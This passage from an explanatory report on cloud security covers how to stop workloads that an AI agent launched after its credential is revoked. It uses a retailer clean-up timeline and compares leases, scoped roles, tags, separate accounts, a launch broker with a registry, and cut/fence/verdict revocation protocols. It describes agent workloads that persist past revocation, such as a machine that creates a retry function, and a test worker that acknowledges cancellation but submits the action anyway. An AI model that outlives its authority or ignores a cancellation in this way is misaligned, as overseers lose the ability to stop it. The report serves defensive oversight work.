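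Grafana Labs had thought its list of credentials was complete. After confirming the second intrusion on 16 May, it widened its response to all its GitHub applications and every credential the intruder might have read. It replaced or suspended the last of these about 30 hours later. The case involved stolen credentials, not leftover workloads, but the retailer's list could also be incomplete.

Lu recommends that an independent verifier confirm a shutdown by checking for running processes, waiting tasks and remaining access. The software that carried out the shutdown, and the agents it stopped, shouldn't be able to change the verifier's criteria or evidence. At the retailer, a colleague with separate read-only access could do this by checking the platforms directly rather than relying on the clean-up script's report.

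A check covers only the workloads the verifier looked for, so a colleague who confirms that the six workloads have stopped hasn't ruled out that others are still running.

### The retailer's clean-up

The retailer's administrator starts at 11:25 and has to stop the hourly function's schedule before the next run at 12:00. In this version, the machine shares its role with the web shop.

| Time | Action | Reason for doing it then |
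|---|---|---|
| 11:25 | Confirm that the agent's process has ended, and deny launches to the agent and to every identity on the list | The machine could create another function |
| 11:35 | Delete the hourly function's schedule and the retry function's rule, disable the GitHub workflow, and remove the cron line | These would start work at 12:00, 23:00 and 02:00, or when a file of failed orders arrives |
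| 11:40 | Save a copy of the dashboard's Deployment, then delete the Deployment | Its ReplicaSet would replace any pod deleted by hand |
| 11:45 | Turn off stop and termination protection on the machine | A later request to terminate it would fail |
| 11:50 | Isolate the machine and delete both functions | Nothing remains that could restart or replace them |
| 11:55 | Deny the named sessions of the machine and the retry function | Copies of their credentials would still work, and the web shop needs the role |
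| 12:10 | Repeat the search | Any function run that began before 11:50 has ended, and most log entries have arrived |
| 12:45 | Revoke the sessions of the dashboard's and the hourly function's AWS roles, and remove the link between the dashboard's service account and AWS | The last pod token has expired |

If the administrator had terminated only the machine, the most visible workload, at 11:25, the bill would have fallen and the list of running machines would have looked normal. But the hourly function would still have read new orders at 12:00, and the retry function would still have been ready to process the next file of failed orders. Terminating the machine would also have destroyed the evidence in its memory.

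The administrator has to wait until the next morning to confirm that the old server didn't upload its logs at 23:00 and that GitHub didn't start the nightly job, which can run late.

The isolated machine also needs an owner and a termination date. Otherwise it will keep running after the investigators have finished with it, with a valid role and a small daily charge. A technician might later mistake the disconnection for a fault and restore its network access. The policy that denies its session would still prevent it from reading the orders, unless someone had removed that policy during cleanup.

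## Can launches be arranged so that a workload ends with its agent?

The retailer's administrator spent most of a morning finding and stopping six workloads. The clean-up would have been shorter if the company had set conditions on launches before it gave the agent a credential at 10:00. AWS, Azure and Google Cloud don't normally end a workload when an administrator revokes the credential that launched it, so companies have to arrange this themselves. Time limits are the easiest to set up. A broker that performs every launch for the agent comes closest to tying the workload to the agent, but costs the most.

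### Time limits

A time limit ends a workload at a set time, even if everyone has forgotten about it. Google Cloud lets customers set a maximum running time for a virtual machine, after which the platform stops or deletes it. Kubernetes lets users set deadlines for Jobs and single pods, and ends their containers when the time is up. On EC2, customers usually build the limit themselves, for example with a one-time schedule that terminates the machine. That termination fails if termination protection is on, so the agent shouldn't have permission to turn it on.

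Limits on a single run don't stop a workload from starting again. Lambda ends each run of the retailer's hourly function after 15 minutes at most, but the schedule then starts another. EventBridge Scheduler lets a schedule have an end date, but GitHub schedules and cron entries can't have one because their timetables have no field for the year. A Kubernetes Deployment has no end date either, since its purpose is to keep pods running.

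A company can also set an end date for the workload's access. On AWS, a role's policy can deny every request after a given time. AWS checks the policy each time the workload uses its credentials, so renewing them doesn't restore access. The program may keep running and adding to the bill, but it can't read the company's orders. Any other program with the same role loses access at the same moment, so the company has to reserve the role for the agent's workloads.

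The right time limit is hard to choose. Suppose the order-processing machine needs about 30 hours, and the retailer allows 48 in case of delays. At 20 cents an hour, the machine can't cost more than $9.60. But if the retailer cancels the project at 10:40 on the first day, the machine can still run for more than 47 hours.

A workload can be made to end with its agent by giving each machine a lease, which is a short time limit that the agent has to keep renewing with its own credential. Suppose each lease lasts 30 minutes and the agent renews it every ten. If the last renewal was at 10:36 and the administrator revokes the credential at 10:40, the lease runs out at 11:06 and a separate program terminates the machine. With a fixed time limit, revoking the credential would not affect when the machine stops. The drawback of a lease is that a crashed agent or a half-hour network failure also ends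 useful work. The program that enforces the leases must be out of the agent's reach, and it must reject requests for long renewals, such as a year.

Zhu and Wang regard leases and short-lived credentials as useful but incomplete. Before a credential expires, an agent may use it to create another credential or to authorize a stored job that never checks the first one again. A lease on the retailer's machine would shut down the machine but not the retry function that the machine created at 10:52.

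### Rules on roles and machine sizes

The retailer could have prevented the retry function by limiting which roles the agent could pass to its workloads. The safest choice is a small set of roles that no other program uses and that can't start workloads, pass roles or create users. With one of these roles, the order-processing machine couldn't have created anything. After the project ended, the administrator could have denied those roles all access without affecting the web shop.

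A list of approved roles doesn't limit an agent that can create new roles with wider access. In AWS, a permissions boundary can prevent this by capping what a role can do, whatever its other policies allow. An administrator can let an agent create only roles that have the boundary.

According to Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026), AWS chief executive Matt Garman wrote in November 2026 that an agent working for an employee should have at most that employee's permissions, and for many jobs fewer. Companies would need to apply the same principle to the roles an agent passes to machines it starts. Otherwise an analyst's agent could have only the analyst's permissions and still start a machine that reads records the analyst can't.

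Rules can also limit the size of machines. AWS calls its organisation-wide rules service control policies, and users of an individual account can't override them. Tobias Schmidt, a consultant quoted by InfoQ, recommends using them to block expensive machine types, which would have stopped the DN42 agent's first five machines from starting.

An agent barred from starting large machines may still start many small ones. Three hundred machines at 20 cents an hour each cost $60 an hour, or $1,440 a day, and every launch complies with the limit on machine size. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, lists among the main unresolved gaps in agent authorization "aggregation bounds", which are limits on what many individually permitted actions can add up to.

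Platforms already offer some limits of this kind on computing power. A Kubernetes quota can cap the number of pods and the total processing power in a namespace. AWS limits the number of processors an account can run in each region. If that limit is 32, an agent could run 544 processors across 17 regions, but only 32 if it were restricted to one.

Service control policies don't apply to the roles that AWS creates for its own services, including the one that Auto Scaling uses. An administrator who blocks large machines should therefore also restrict which Auto Scaling groups the agent can create or change. The main drawbacks of these rules are that they sometimes block launches the company wanted and that someone has to keep the lists current.

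### Compulsory tags

A tag is a name and value attached to a cloud resource, such as "project: order-data". AWS policies can block a launch unless the request includes a particular tag. They can also require the tag to match one on the role or session that sends the request, so an agent on the order project can't label its machines as part of the web shop. The administrator should deny the agent permission to change or remove tags after launch.

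At the end of the project, the administrator can find everything with the tag by searching every region, without working through the event log. If the company applies the same rule to the machine's role, the results include the retry function, because everything the machine creates must then have the tag.

Some AWS services don't accept tags in the request that creates a resource, and a line in a cron table has nowhere to put one. A tag also doesn't stop a workload by itself, so some companies run a clean-up program that deletes tagged resources after a certain date. But if a colleague sets up a production server by copying the settings of the agent's machine, including the tag, the program will delete that server.

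### A separate account for each agent

InfoQ recommends running each agent workload in its own account within the company's AWS organisation, so that strict rules there don't affect anything else. Clean-up is also easier, because everything in the account belongs to the agent's work and nobody has to trace who created it.

The administrator can start with a service control policy that denies every action in the account. This cuts off every role the workloads use, including any the administrator doesn't know about, while the web shop in the main account keeps working. Auto Scaling groups need separate attention because AWS's own roles are exempt from the policy. The administrator then deletes the contents of the account, usually with a script that covers every region.

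Other platforms make the last step easier. Shutting down a Google Cloud project stops its services and billing, and the customer has 30 days to restore the project. Deleting an Azure resource group deletes the resources in it. The main drawback of deleting a Kubernetes namespace is that other teams' programs in it disappear too, and giving the agent its own namespace avoids this.

The data that the agent needs is often in a different account. The retailer could keep its orders in the main account and add a rule to the storage bucket that lets one role in the agent's account read them. Removing that rule stops every workload with that role from reading the orders, even if it is still running. The administrator still has to delete any copies the workloads have already made, along with the rest of the agent's account.

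Giving the agent its own account works poorly when its job is to change existing systems. The retailer asked its agent to modernise the company's order handling, and that work probably can't be done entirely in an empty account. Deleting the agent's account would leave the GitHub workflow and the cron entry in place, along with anything the agent had changed in the main account. Each new account also needs its own network connections, logging and alarms.

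### A broker that launches on the agent's behalf

With a broker, the agent has no permission to launch anything. It sends a request to a separate program, which decides whether to make the launch. He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Execution Broker*, describe and test a broker for changes to cloud systems. A change goes through these steps:

1. The agent proposes an operation, with its target and exact inputs.
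2. A separate admission service checks the proposal against the company's policies and, if it passes, signs a certificate that has an expiry time and can be used only once.
3. The broker checks the signature and the expiry time, compares the request with the certificate, and confirms that the target system hasn't changed too much since the approval.
4. The broker obtains short-lived credentials for that operation and carries it out.
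5. The broker writes a signed record of the result.

This works only if the agent can't bypass the broker. On AWS, He and Yu use service control policies to block high-risk changes by anyone except the broker and the sessions it creates. Applied to launches, the same rule would also stop the order-processing machine from creating the retry function directly.

An operator can cancel approvals that the broker hasn't yet acted on by raising a central revocation number. Every certificate contains the number that was current when the admission service signed it, and the broker rejects certificates with an older number. Each copy of the broker checks the central number every five seconds. In the tests, the broker took at most 5.2 seconds to start refusing all old certificates. If the retailer had raised the number at 10:40, launches approved earlier could have gone through for only about five more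 seconds.

He and Yu also tested the broker with nine kinds of faulty or unauthorised request, including reused certificates and requests that didn't match their approval. The broker blocked all 1,000 cases of each kind. It added a median of 28 milliseconds to a change on Kubernetes and 137 milliseconds to a change to an AWS firewall rule, which is negligible for a machine that will run for hours.

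These results don't show that a broker can end a workload. He and Yu designed the attacks themselves, and their experiments changed pods and firewall rules but didn't launch machines. A machine the broker has already started keeps running under its own role when the operator raises the revocation number. The paper also gives a 60-second lifetime for the Kubernetes tokens the broker requests, although Kubernetes normally refuses to issue tokens that last less than ten minutes.

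### The launch registry

A broker becomes much more useful for clean-ups if it keeps a launch registry, a record outside the agent of every workload it started and the identity each one uses. He and Yu's broker records the certificate, the times and the result of each operation. Someone who has to stop the workloads needs more than that. The retailer's registry might contain these entries:

| Field | Order-processing machine | Hourly function |
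|---|---|---|
| Location | Main AWS account, Ireland | Main AWS account, Ireland |
| Identity | The machine's role | The function's role |
| What can start it again | Anyone who may start stopped machines | The hourly schedule, which has its own role |
| Purpose | Order-data project | Order-data project |
| End date | 48 hours after launch | End of project |
| How to stop it | Turn off protection, then terminate | Delete the schedule, then the function |

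The broker has to create an entry before it sends the launch request. If it started the machine first and crashed before recording it, the machine would be running with no entry. He and Yu's broker reserves the certificate's single-use number in a database before it acts, and attaches an identifier to the request. After a crash, it looks up the identifier on the platform to see whether the request went through. In 50 simulated crashes, it made no duplicate changes and recorded the correct result for every change it had attempted. Some platforms don't support this lookup. On those, an administrator should treat an unfinished entry as a running workload until someone has checked.

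The platform doesn't stop an agent's workloads when its credential is revoked, but a company with a complete registry can run a program that does. The program stops every workload listed for the project, starting with the triggers.

The broker has drawbacks that the simpler designs don't. If it fails, no agent can change anything. It holds the permissions that the company took away from its agents, which makes it a valuable target for intruders. It also can't determine whether an approved launch was a good idea. And if the company leaves even one route around it, such as an old key on a server, the registry will be incomplete without anyone knowing.

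The table below applies three of the designs to the retailer's workloads.

| Workload | Time limits | Agent's own account or namespace | Broker with a registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine | Ends on time | Deleted with the account | Listed |
| Hourly function | Stops if its schedule has an end date | Deleted with the account | Listed |
| Kubernetes Deployment | Keeps running | Deleted with the namespace | Listed, if the cluster accepts changes only from the broker |
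| GitHub workflow | Keeps its schedule | Remains | Listed only if the broker also controls changes to the repository |
| Cron entry | Keeps its schedule | Remains | Missing, if the agent can log in to the server |
| Retry function | Remains, because its rule has no end date | Deleted with the account | Refused, or listed if the broker approves it |

### A cut, a fence and a verdict

Stopping everything in the registry doesn't prove that the agent's authority has ended. A message may still be waiting in a queue, or a service may have accepted a request that it hasn't yet carried out. Zhu and Wang's three-part protocol is a way to check whether the authority has ended.

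**The cut** ends the old authority at its source. Suppose a central record lists the order-data project's authority as version 1. If the operator retires version 1 at 10:40, nobody can obtain or pass on permissions under it after that. The cut also finalizes the lists of services to check and messages already in transit, but it doesn't stop work authorized earlier.

A **fence** is a rule at each service that refuses requests made under version 1. Services install their fences at slightly different times. If the order storage service installs its fence three seconds after the cut, it refuses a version 1 request that arrives at four seconds. A request it accepted at two seconds stands, but the service has to issue a receipt for it. The services' clocks don't have to agree, because each service only has to determine whether a request came before or after its own fence.

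**The verdict** combines the reports from all the services:

- *Quiescent* means that every service on the list has a fence, and that all work under the old authority has ended, moved to another authority or been covered by a receipt.
- *Not quiescent* means that someone has found a particular task, message or request that is still live.
- *Indeterminate* means that evidence is missing or contradictory.

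Waiting longer never changes either of the last two verdicts to the first. A known leftover also takes precedence over missing evidence, so one live task makes the verdict "not quiescent" even if half the services haven't reported.

The protocol tracks each message individually because separate checks can miss one in transit. Those checks could correctly show that the retailer's machine has nothing left to send and that a queue is empty while a message is travelling between them.

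The retailer's old server has no fence and no way to report what the agent scheduled there, so the verdict would be "indeterminate" however carefully the administrator dealt with AWS. Leaving a service off the list would be worse, because the guarantee covers only listed services. The verdict could then be "quiescent" while the unlisted service still accepted the agent's requests.

A verdict of "quiescent" also concerns only authority, and Zhu and Wang say explicitly that processes may still be running. The order-processing machine could keep adding $4.80 a day to the bill after every service had started refusing its requests.

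### What the tests showed

Zhu and Wang compared three ways of stopping an action that a worker program had already scheduled. In each test, the worker first confirmed that it had scheduled the action. The test program then cancelled the work, and the worker acknowledged the cancellation but submitted the action anyway.

The service rejected the action only when a fence followed the cut. The timing was the same throughout, so the fence made the difference.

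This comparison accounts for five of the 17 test cases. The others cover crashes, incomplete evidence and misuse of the records:

| Situation | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | Late action accepted |
| Cut without a fence | 1 | Late action accepted; not quiescent |
| Cut with a fence | 2 | Late action rejected; quiescent |
| Cut with a fence, then a restart or a process with outdated information | 2 | Late action rejected; quiescent |
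| Actions accepted before the fence, with receipts | 1 | Quiescent |
| Unfinished work, or a message in transit | 2 | Not quiescent |
| Missing fence, or a service that can't report | 2 | Indeterminate |
| Work moved to another authority | 1 | Quiescent |
| Attempts to reuse, invent or reopen records, or to act on partial authority | 4 | Refused |

A second program, which shares no code with the one that ran the tests, reached the same results from the records. It also rejected all 44 records the researchers had deliberately altered.

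The actions were inert records in a local file, and the tests involved no cloud service. The results are good evidence that the software follows the protocol's rules, but they don't show that AWS, GitHub or any other provider could take part.

The closest AWS equivalent to a fence is probably a policy that denies a role all actions. The policy may take a few minutes to apply, and AWS doesn't report which requests it accepts in the meantime. The retailer could identify some of them from logs of individual file reads, but only if it had turned those logs on beforehand.

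### Workloads that should survive

Ending every workload with its agent would sometimes do harm. For example, the retailer's accounts department might rely on the hourly function for new orders.

As in the earlier example, Zhu and Wang would let the function continue if the department had approved it independently and that approval was still valid. This hand-over can't change the work, so the function couldn't use it to start reading payment records. Anything the function had created would need its own hand-over.

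In one test, the replacement authority had been updated to version 2, and the hand-over succeeded using that version. In another, an action needed two authorities, and the service refused it when the worker presented only one, so a company can't keep a workload running with only part of the approval it needs.

On AWS, the retailer could do something similar by hand. It could give the function a new role that the accounts department owns, put a new owner and end date in the registry, and then deny all permissions to the old role. It would have to do the same for the function's schedule.

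Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, address the same objection for agents that delegate work to each other. They treat the delegations as a network, in which each link means that one agent has authorized another. An agent keeps its authority as long as at least one unbroken chain of links connects it to a trusted starting point. When someone withdraws a link, the agents that should lose authority are:

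*agents reachable before the withdrawal − agents reachable after it*

Suppose the retailer's sales agent and billing agent both delegate to a reporting agent. If the retailer withdraws the sales agent's delegation to the reporting agent, the reporting agent still has one from the billing agent, so it should keep running. A simpler system that revokes everything below the withdrawn delegation would shut it down.

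Liu and colleagues tested this on LangGraph workflows. They chose 320 withdrawals in which the agent at the other end of the link had a second source of authority. In all 320, VERA kept the agent and the simpler method revoked it. Across 1,960 withdrawals, the simpler method revoked exactly the right agents in only 35.7%.

Revoking too little is more dangerous for security than revoking too much. Some systems revoke only within one organisation or department, so agents elsewhere that depend on the same link keep working. In the experiments, this method missed agents in all 880 cases where the revocation should have crossed such a boundary.

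VERA also handles several withdrawals at once. Suppose the retailer withdraws both the sales and the billing links to the reporting agent. A system that checks each link separately, assuming the other is still in place, revokes nothing, even though the agent has no authority left. In randomly generated networks, this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21% of the combinations tested.

The LangGraph evidence comes from 25 combinations of workflow and input that the researchers designed and ran 20 times each, so it doesn't show how often shared agents occur in practice. VERA assumes that any one source of authority is enough, and it doesn't specify how news of a revocation reaches every service. It covers agents, and would cover a virtual machine only if someone recorded the launch as a link.

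Under VERA, a shared worker continues if it has a second source of authority. Zhu and Wang argue that this isn't enough, because a task begun under the withdrawn authority could continue because the other is still valid. If the sales agent had asked the reporting agent to email a customer list, VERA's rule would keep the reporting agent authorized, and the email might still go out. Zhu and Wang's protocol would hold back that task until someone with independent authority approved it. Their rule seems safer for leftover workloads, although it needs a record of the authority behind each task.

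### New controls and spending limits in late 2026

AWS announced several controls for agents at re:Invent in December 2026. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) reports a preview of separate identities for individual agents. These should make it easier to find and block an agent's own requests, but a machine the agent started with another role would presumably still use that role.

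AWS also previewed Greenlight, which turns plain-language instructions into rules for agents. According to ETV Bharat's *AWS re:Invent 20926* (2026), software can check these rules separately from the AI model, so compliance doesn't depend on the model's judgment. A company might use Greenlight to forbid launches without an end date, if it covers the agent's launch tool.

The new spending limits in Amazon Bedrock Gateway apply to requests to AI models. Goldstuck, in *AWS re:Invent*, quotes Garman as saying that each user, group or application can have a dollar budget "enforced before a request ever gets to the model". This improves on AWS Budgets, which responds to billing data that is hours old. CIOL's *AWS Targets Faster Application Launches and Lower AI Costs for Scaling Businesses* (2026) describes the Gateway as a gated preview, so most customers can't use it yet.

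None of these reports mentions a spending limit for virtual machines, functions or containers. The Gateway could have reduced the $14,000 bill for stolen access to Claude models if the agency had also blocked requests that bypassed it. It would not have affected the DN42 agent's machines. CIOL mentions optional spending limits for extra usage on AWS Amplify, a service for hosting web applications, but those limits wouldn't apply to an ordinary machine that an agent starts.

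For general computing, the controls that work before the money is spent are still limits on machine types, regions and the number of processors.

The announcements also don't cover the retailer's workloads outside AWS. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at the research company Forrester, told Observer that large companies will have agents across several clouds and applications and will need to govern them together. She doesn't think the industry has fully solved that problem. The retailer has a small version of it, because even a perfect AWS control wouldn't affect the cron job on the old server.
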